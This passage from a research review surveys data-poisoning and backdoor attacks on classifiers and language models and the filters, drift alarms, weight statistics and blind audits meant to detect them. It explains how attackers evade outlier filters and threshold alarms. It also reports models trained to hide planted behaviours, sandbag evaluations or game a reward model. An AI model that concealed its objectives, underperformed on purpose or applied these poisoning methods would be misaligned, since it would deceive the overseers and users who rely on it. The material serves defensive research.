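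That would be far too many mistakes for a filter that bans users, but discarding a document does little harm. The developer can discard everything the filter flags, losing 0.1% of the data, without needing to know which documents were poisoned. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The loss matters more if the filter's mistakes fall mainly on one kind of text, such as a dialect or a technical subject.

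A developer can measure a filter's catch rate only on poison they already have. A new attack may look quite different, so the filter may catch less of it. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of poison, an attacker has to plant 25,000. If the filter catches only half of an unfamiliar kind, 500 are enough, and if it catches 5%, about 263 are.

Experiments on simple classifiers show how far an attacker can deliberately lower the share of poisoned examples that filters catch. The attacker supplied poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and a filter then removed the 5% of examples in each category that looked most unusual. Researchers tried five such filters, including one that measured how far an example lay from the average of its category and one that measured how far it lay from its nearest neighbours. The filters defeated every existing attack the researchers tried, but nobody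 had designed those attacks to evade filters.

The researchers then designed attacks to get past the filters. To pass the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker places several poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours. To pass the filter based on distance from the average, the attacker searches for the most damaging examples within the permitted distance. Despite the filters, the attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Each poisoned example could look normal because the damage came from the examples' combined effect. However, the attacker knew the clean training data and the test questions, which an outsider usually wouldn't, and the attacks worked less well on two image datasets.

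### Phantom Transfer

With language models, an attacker may not need to put anything suspicious in the text. One example is subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits between models. In experiments reported in 2025, a "student" model became more positive about owls after training on strings of random numbers from a "teacher" model with a preference for owls. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, which makes it hard to use in a real attack.

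In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works across model families. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. They used around 100 search patterns to remove answers that referred to the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any it rated even slightly sympathetic to the target. This left answers such as temperature conversions and one-line definitions.

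The researchers fine-tuned student models on these answers and asked each one 50 differently worded questions about its favourite country, religion or leader, depending on the target. The poisoned students often named the target, even after the researchers had applied defences to the data, while students trained on similar short answers from a neutral teacher almost never did.

The tests covered 11 defences, including a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. In the informed filter, GPT-5.1-mini received a full description of the attack, including the target and the teacher, and removed examples that looked suspicious. In the paraphrasing defence, the same model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often, in percent, two students named the target when the teacher was Gemma-3.

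| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, informed filter | GPT-4.1, paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 Mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed filter | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

The informed filter found only 1.4% to 5.8% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples. Filters of the same kind had caught every poisoned example from several older attacks, so a weak method does not by itself explain the result. But the attackers had used GPT-5.1-mini to clean their data, and the informed filter used the same model to look for what that cleaning had missed. This makes Phantom Transfer an adaptive attack on that filter, and a different or stronger model might find more of the poisoned examples.

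Paraphrasing didn't reliably stop the attack, but it reduced the average over the four targets from 59.8% to 32.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 56.8% to 39.0% for GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of even the best defences as marginal, which seems too pessimistic about paraphrasing.

Four other defences converted each example into a list of numbers and looked for unusual examples or clusters. With these defences in place, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 30% to 82% of the time. The last defence was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets, which a defender would not have in practice. It stopped the attack when the target was Stalin, but the model still named the other three targets 34% to 56% of the time.

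Most of these experiments used fine-tuning data that were entirely poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred such examples would therefore probably do nothing in a large web corpus, unlike the 250 documents that created a backdoor. The attack is a more realistic danger for a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier. That developer would do better to check where the data came from than to inspect each example.

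The method was also tested only on preferences, so the results don't show that it can teach a model to write faulty code or run an attacker's script. The strength of its effect was hard to predict. In further tests, data favouring Reagan led Qwen3-14B to name him 96% of the time, but Gemma-4-12B only 6%. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, but they have not identified which features of the text carry the preference. They also did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

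### Comparing one version with another

A developer who can't find poison in the data may still notice its effect by running the same tests on every new version of a model. Whether slow changes show up depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison.

Suppose the library updates its chatbot every week, and an attacker makes each version recommend one publisher's novels 5% more often than the last. An alarm that sounds when recommendations rise by more than 10% over the previous week will never go off. After 15 weeks, recommendations have more than doubled, since 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08. Boiling-frog poisoning exploits the same weakness in network detectors.

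If the library instead compares every version with the original, the alarm sounds in week two, when the increase reaches 10.25%. But the alarm also sounds in week ten if recommendations grow by 1% a week because the publisher is becoming more popular. The library therefore has to work out what caused the increase. If it mistakes an attack for legitimate growth and resets the baseline, the attacker can start again from the higher level.

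A compromise is to compare each version with the one from 26 weeks earlier. An attacker then has to keep growth under about 0.37% a week to stay below the 10% alarm, so doubling the recommendations takes more than three and a half years. Legitimate growth above that rate would still cause alarms. The longer comparison mainly slows the attack, which helps if the developer regularly discards old data or if attackers lose interest.

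Test scores also vary by chance, which can hide a small shift in any single comparison. A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses over many versions. If xₜ is the score of version t, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for harmless variation, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k),

and the alarm sounds when Sₜ exceeds a limit h.

Suppose scores on a test of favouritism follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and poison raises the average to 11. An alarm that checks one score at a time and sounds above 13 has a 2.3% chance of catching each poisoned version, so it takes about 44 versions on average to sound. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the running total grows by about 0.5 per poisoned version and reaches the limit after about ten versions. On average, either alarm would sound by chance less than once in 700 clean versions.

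These figures assume that μ is known and constant. If the library keeps recalculating μ from recent versions, the attacker's changes gradually become part of the baseline. The figures also assume that chance errors are independent from one version to the next, but successive versions of a model share most of their training data, so a run of slightly high scores may occur without an attack. An attacker who knows k can keep the shift below 0.5, which will usually avoid an alarm for a long time but also limits what the attack can achieve.

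None of these methods helps if the developer measures the wrong thing. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss a backdoor, and gave little warning of the accumulative attacks by Pang and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which might reveal a change that doesn't show up in its answers to test questions.

### Searching for a rare trigger

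Suppose a backdoor responds to one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that an audit of 10,000 random prompts includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, auditors would need to test about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and they would also have to recognise the bad answer. A service that receives ten million prompts a day would meet the trigger about ten times a day. If the trigger is an invented string that only the attacker uses, random prompts will almost never contain it.

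Auditors can do better by searching for signs of the trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples. It gets the model to reproduce such examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests whether any of those strings makes the model behave suspiciously. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

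The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers did not run the whole scanner, but it would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

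Auditors who have the weights can also look for a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces that fine-tuning left in the weights. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method failed on both backdoors that were trained to keep this statistic low, and that training did not make the backdoors less effective. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the weights, so a better way of combining the parts might recover it, though an attacker could adapt to that too.

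### Auditing agents and access to internals

An audit can also start from the behaviour instead of the trigger. Auditors who suspect that a model favours a company or flatters its users can write prompts to bring this out. Blind auditing exercises test whether auditors can find such behaviour without knowing what the organisers planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test.

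Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

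The agent's success rate varied widely around this average. With the best tool, it succeeded on more than 80% of runs with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. An auditor's success rate on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another. In the backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, poison written as descriptive prose outlasted poison written as conversations. If the *AuditBench* result also holds for poison in pretraining, the longer-lasting kind may be easier to find, although a rare trigger would still make it harder.

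Access to the model's internals gave the agent limited help. Averaged over five tools that read or alter internal activity, its success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It barely changed on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, meant to make a model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool, mistook it for noise or failed to interpret it. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect the agent's limitations, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

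Internal signals can be very clear when researchers know what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers needed the trigger to find those features, and the features that detected it did not necessarily control the switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more useful work on models with deliberately planted backdoors, in which simple detectors identified when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and no information about the trigger. Such a detector works at the moment of the attack, so an operator could run it on a deployed model without first finding the trigger.

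The audits of Phantom Transfer show how a trigger affects detection. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models four direct questions, on topics such as their loyalties, and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged models with a constant preference for Reagan every time, and a clean model 30% of the time. It correctly identified the problem as biased sentiment in 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Petri, an automated auditing agent released in 2025, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

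Another version had a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. For this version, direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% for a clean model. GPT-5 never identified a backdoor from the answers. The questions about loyalty didn't mention Reagan, so the auditors were mostly examining the model's normal behaviour.

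### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

When an audit fails to find a backdoor, a better audit might still succeed, but cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no audit could detect some kinds of backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

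Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves differently from the original only when an input carries a valid signature. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor this way. An auditor with the weights might see the part that checks signatures, so this proof covers only black-box audits.

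The second construction resists auditors who can see all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honest model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have.

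*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to networks with many layers. A dishonest trainer produces models with almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind a model is. The trainer holds a secret that lets them change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, for example to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one. Finding such a pair of inputs without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

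Their proof also requires the network's first layer to consist of random numbers that training never changes, and to greatly compress the input. In the remaining layers, small changes to the input must produce small changes in the output, and large changes must produce large ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because developers train the first layer along with the rest. Another construction covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the cryptographic technique behind it as far from practical.

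The attacker in all these proofs controls the model, as with dormant poisoning, so the proofs matter most to a customer who accepts a finished model from a supplier they don't trust. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a customer could supply the random numbers or require proof that the supplier chose them fairly, so that security doesn't depend on finding the backdoor afterwards.

Theoretical work is somewhat encouraging for defenders when attackers can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that respond to a general rule, such as a writing style, instead of one fixed string. Blocking individual triggers is useless because the attacker can always write new ones, so the defender needs to work out the rule.

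Suppose the attacker installs the backdoor with m examples, each labelled according to whether it should trigger the bad behaviour. The training process has then learned the rule for when to trigger that behaviour, so a defender with m similar examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. This means the attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient process can learn from examples. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who also tailors the training inputs to a secret, or who tampers with the weights.

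Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret in a list of 16 numbers. When the secret was a single position in the list, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 trigger examples and a matching set of harmless ones. The defender's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the secret involved all 16 numbers in a complicated way, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

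The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which most auditors lack. Kaneko also tried generating them with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, though it usually took more examples than the attacker had needed, and it mostly failed at ten. When the search fails, the examples may have to come from an investigation after someone has used the backdoor.

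## Evaluation designs for patient and adaptive poisoners

Most tests of defences against poisoning limit how many training examples the attacker may change. Each insertion or removal usually counts as one change, so replacing a document counts as two. The defence holds on a given question if no set of changes within the limit can make the model answer wrongly.

Such a limit is useful when extra poison is hard to add. But people who post on the web can often post more with almost no effort, and one person can pose as many contributors to a service that learns from its users. A count also doesn't distinguish 250 pages posted in one afternoon from 250 posted over 25 months, although moderators, filters and monthly retraining may affect them quite differently.

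### Measuring an attack by its dates

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attacker by time instead. Each training example has a "birth date", the date when it became available for collection. While the attack lasts, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples, but can't backdate them. Two measures describe the attack:

- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. If the first poisoned example dates from period t₁ and collection ends in period T, earliness is T − t₁ + 1.
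- Duration is how long the attack lasted. If the last poisoned example dates from period t₂, duration is t₂ − t₁ + 1.

Suppose a prankster posts false pages about a detective's cat from March to May, and a developer stops collecting data in December. The attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three.

The rule against backdating is realistic if the collector records the dates. Anyone can print a false date on a web page, but an attacker can't easily change the record of when a crawler first collected the text. The developer has to record a date for the text, not just for its address, because someone who buys an expired domain can put new text at an old address.

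Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 headlines that HuffPost, a US news site, published over 71 months between 2012 and 2017. A classifier assigns each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. The first 36 months serve only as training data. For each later month, the classifier learns from earlier months and then labels that month's headlines. There are 91,329 test cases in total.

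The score is the robust fraction, the share of test headlines that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within a given limit on earliness or duration. When the limit is zero months, the robust fraction equals ordinary accuracy.

### Letting monthly models vote

Wang and Feizi designed temporal aggregation to show that a defence can do well on this measure. In its simplest form, the operator trains a separate model on each month's data, and the latest k models vote on every answer. If an attack began τ months ago, only the latest τ models can have learned from the poison. At worst, all τ vote for the same wrong answer.

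Among the older models, let W be the number that vote for the winning answer and R the number that vote for a rival. The attack can't have changed the result if, for every rival,

W > R + τ.

Suppose the library keeps 12 monthly versions of its question filter, each trained on one month of readers' questions. Ten versions vote to block a new question. The two that vote to allow it are one of the latest three versions and one of the oldest seven. The library allows a question if the vote is tied.

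| Months open to attack | Votes of the older models, block to allow | Worst possible total, block to allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 3 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 4 | Blocked |
| Latest 4 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 5 | Blocked |
| Latest 5 | 6 to 1 | 6 to 6 | Allowed |

The decision to block is therefore certain to survive any attack that began within the last four months, even if the attacker wrote almost every question the library received in that time. The guarantee doesn't extend to five months, although it would if the library blocked questions when the vote was tied.

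The calculation also works if the data are already poisoned. If poison produced the 10-to-2 vote, the attack must have begun at least five months ago, so investigators would know to search the older data too.

In this example, the guarantee for attack duration is a month shorter. A three-month attack at any point in the year could change at most three votes, which would still leave a 7 to 5 majority for blocking. A four-month attack could corrupt four models that would have voted to block, forcing a tie.

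On the headlines, a single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. By having 24 monthly models vote, Wang and Feizi could guarantee a "sizable share" of the answers against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. With more voters, the guarantee covered longer periods and accuracy fell only slightly.

Training each model on several months of data weakened the guarantee for duration, because one poisoned month could then affect several models. If each of 12 voting models learns from 12 months of data, one poisoned month can corrupt all of them. Using more months also didn't reliably improve accuracy. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on 12 months of data instead of one, its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel headlines but fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news.

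The guarantee holds however much poison an attacker adds over a short time, but it fails if the attacker is patient enough. Even when all k monthly models agree, an attacker who started k/2 months ago could have corrupted half of them. To guarantee an answer against a prankster who has been posting for 25 months, a developer would need at least 51 monthly models that all agree.

The attack may still fail once the guarantee no longer applies. Each model trains on one month of data, so a poisoned page can affect only one model's vote. An attacker who posts ten pages a month gives each model only ten to learn from, not the full 250. Temporal aggregation therefore forces a patient attacker to post enough pages to poison a model in each of many months.

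The defence takes little compute for small classifiers. The operator trains one new model a month and keeps the old ones. In the benchmark, all the voting models share RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that converts each headline into 768 numbers, and differ only in a small final layer. RoBERTa runs once per headline, so 24 votes take little more compute than one.

However, the guarantee covers only the data used to train the final layers. If someone had poisoned RoBERTa's training data, the poisoning could have affected every voter. To protect pretraining in the same way, a developer would have to train many large models on text from different periods, run all of them for each answer, and accept that each had learned from only part of the text.

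Voting also works only when there are few possible answers. Twenty-four chatbots asked to summarise a novel will write 24 different summaries, with no obvious majority. Temporal aggregation looks more practical for the filters and other classifiers around a language model than for the model itself.

### Testing a model while it learns

Researchers can also simulate attacks on a model that keeps learning. The result depends on what they let the attacker see and when they measure the damage. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares two such tests with the usual offline one.

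| Test | What the attacker sees | Where the poison goes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The whole dataset | Anywhere, since all the data arrive together | The final model |
| Semi-online | The whole stream of data, including the future | Any point in the stream | The final model |
| Fully online | The stream so far | Points fixed in advance | Errors on clean examples throughout the stream |

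The semi-online test comes from a 2018 paper by Wang and Chaudhuri, who found that poison worked best at the end of the stream. An attacker who can wait until the end is very powerful, but few real attackers know when training will stop. The fully online test is more realistic, and it counts damage that clean data later repairs.

In both online tests, a simple classifier adjusts its weights after every example, and a filter discards examples that look unusual. The attacker knows the filter's rule and threshold. Wang and colleagues tried four attacks in the semi-online test. One had beaten many filters in offline tests but was ineffective here because it ignored the order in which the model learned. The other three worked well against weak filters. An evaluator who used only the offline attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

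The weakest filter limited only the overall size of an example. The best, the slab defence, drew a line between the averages of the two categories and measured each example's distance from its own category's average along that line. On some datasets it could block every attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

In the fully online test, the same share of poison can do far more damage on one task than on another. In one invented task, each input is either 1 or −1, and the model has to learn its sign. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, because the model can learn the task from a single clean example. In a second invented task, there are 10,000 separate features, and each clean example concerns only one. The same share of poison can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean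 examples, with a probability above 99%.

Tests on real data followed this pattern. In streams of 400 to 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, the classifier made the fewest errors on breast cancer records with nine measurements each. It made the most on film reviews, where attacks on weak filters caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Clean data can evidently correct a model between poisoned examples if the task is easy, so a test on an easy task may underestimate a slow attack on a hard one.

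Error rates were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters usually did worse because they removed too much of what the classifier had to learn.

In all these tests, the researchers built the filter from clean data and never updated it, so only the classifier learned from the attacker's examples. The tests therefore leave out the feedback loop behind boiling-frog attacks.

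### How test settings change the result

Poisoning tests can also exaggerate the danger. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four published attacks on image classifiers, then changed one part of the setup at a time. In settings close to the originals, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of 100 trials.

Two of the attacks try to make the classifier mislabel one particular target image. In feature collision, the attacker alters training images so that the classifier's internal description of them resembles its description of the target. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's description with those of several poisoned images. In the original papers, both attacks were tested on models trained with the Adam optimiser. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a more common optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped the training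 images, as most developers do, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%.

Other realistic changes had large effects too. One backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% against a more widely used type of network. The success rates of three of the four attacks fell below 20% when the attacker prepared the poison on a different type of network from the victim's. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target image was mirrored, so it would be a poor way to hide a real car from a camera.

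The original tests were also small and narrow. The feature collision and convex polytope papers used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and mostly tested attacks meant to make a model confuse one particular pair of categories, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Success rates changed greatly when Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the pairs at random. Success rates also changed, with no consistent pattern, when they varied the size of the dataset but kept the poisoned share at 1%. The poisoned share alone is therefore not enough to compare attacks tested on different datasets.

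The risk could be higher than these figures, because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested existing attack methods in new settings. An attacker who expected flipped images could design poison to survive flipping.

Averaging over randomly chosen targets can also hide large differences in how often attacks succeed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took 100 pictures of aeroplanes and tried to make a classifier put each one in each of nine wrong categories. They poisoned 1% of the training data and repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked every time and 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

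An attacker who can choose among many similar targets will have a higher success rate than average, while one who needs a particular image may have a much lower one. Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success rates on the images that are hardest to poison, which they call the "worst case". Those images are the worst case for the attacker, but a defender has more reason to worry about the easiest ones, so a useful evaluation would report both.

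Xu and colleagues also estimated which images are vulnerable without attacking them. They trained 100 clean classifiers from different random starting points and recorded how often each image received the right label during training. The attack succeeded on 47.3% of tries for the aeroplane images that the classifiers labelled correctly most often, and on 93.8% for those they labelled correctly least often.

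The method is better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14, and the method didn't work consistently on a second image collection with 200 categories. Adding more poison also did little to overcome the differences between images. For a small group of the most resistant images, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

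### Blind auditing exercises

Unlike a real investigator, the researchers who judge the results of the tests above know what the poison is supposed to do. Blind auditing exercises therefore keep the planted behaviour secret from the people searching for it.

Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal this when questioned. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the search with better tools.

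A second exercise that year went worse for the investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless decoys, which the exercise by Marks and colleagues had lacked. The team could give any of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the investigators.

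The second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three decoys as sandbagging. It classified two of the five correctly after a further 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test.

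If the investigators had flagged every model, they would also have scored two out of five, but without the decoys that strategy would have looked perfect.

Training on a single correct example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the decoys, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging. The training is still useful to a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do and may not need that proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities for other reasons. With one team of investigators and so few models, the exercise can't provide a reliable detection rate.

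The automated audits in *AuditBench* succeeded these exercises in 2026. An AI agent can start each search with no memory of the last, so Sheshadri and colleagues could run 16 searches for every combination of model and tool.

The benchmark has two weaknesses as a blind test. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the reported results include behaviours from those 12.

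In these exercises, the organisers planted the behaviour directly through fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow changes may be easier to find than behaviours that develop more diffusely. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about whether an auditor could find a behaviour that came from years of scattered web pages.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs above with four from earlier sections. A defence "updates" if it learns from new data during the test.

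| Design | Does the attacker know the defence? | Is poison spread over time? | Does the defence update? | Stages of language-model training covered | Are the testers blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised attacks on image classifiers | No defence tested | No | No | None | No |
| Dated headlines with monthly voting | Yes, since the guarantee covers any attack within the time limit | Yes | Yes | None | No |
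| Fully online learning | Yes | Yes | No | None | No |
| Water plant detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| HALFLIFE | Partly, through feedback from filters | No | No | Collection to fine-tuning, in separate experiments | No |
| Command-line agents with backdoors | No defence tested | No | No | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | No |
| Phantom Transfer | Partly | No | No | Fine-tuning | No, and one filter had a full description of the attack |
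| Sandbagging exercise | Partly | No | No | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Automated audits of 56 models | Partly | No | No | Fine-tuning | Yes |

None of these designs combines blind testers with poison spread over time. They also don't test slow poisoning of a language model against a filter that keeps updating, or follow a poisoned document through every stage from collection to the finished model while the attacker adapts. The tests that best account for time use small classifiers, and those that cover the most stages of language-model training add all the poison at once.

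An experiment could fill part of this gap by comparing slow and sudden poisoning at an equal total dose. Researchers would divide a collection of dated web text into 24 monthly batches and train a small language model on them in order. The planted behaviour would be harmless, such as a tendency to recommend one invented publisher. They would write 2,400 poisoned documents in advance and use them in different ways:

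- In the slow condition, they submit 100 documents in each of the 24 months.
- In the sudden condition, they submit all 2,400 in one month. Separate runs use an early, a middle and a late month, because later clean training may weaken early poison.
- In the adaptive condition, they again submit 100 a month, but the attacker may rewrite each batch after learning which earlier documents passed the filter. The researchers report the attacker's access and computing budget, as in any adaptive test.
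- In the clean condition, they submit 2,400 harmless documents of the same length and style, on the same monthly schedule as the slow condition.

Each condition would be run with a fixed filter and with a filter that retrains every month on the documents it has accepted. The sudden condition has three versions, which brings the total to six conditions. Five repetitions of each condition with each filter would require 60 training runs, fewer than the 72 models Souly and colleagues trained. Repetition matters because identically poisoned models can behave very differently, as Hu and colleagues found with their agents. Every model would then go through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

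The filter may catch more of a sudden burst, so submitting equal numbers of documents doesn't guarantee that equal numbers reach the training data. The researchers would repeat the slow and sudden conditions without a filter, so that all 2,400 documents reach the model. If slow poisoning is stronger only when there is a filter, its advantage comes from getting past the filter. If it is stronger without one too, the timing also affects how the model learns. Another set of runs would shuffle the same documents throughout the 24 months to test whether their monthly order matters.

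A separate team would audit the finished models without knowing the planted behaviour or how many models had it. Some of the clean models would have harmless quirks, so that the test could measure false alarms. Before learning the answer, the auditors would record a probability that each model was poisoned. Half of the auditors would receive only the finished models, and the other half would also receive the monthly versions and the dated training data. Comparing the two groups would show whether the extra records help auditors detect slow poisoning, and whether they help enough to justify the cost of storing them.
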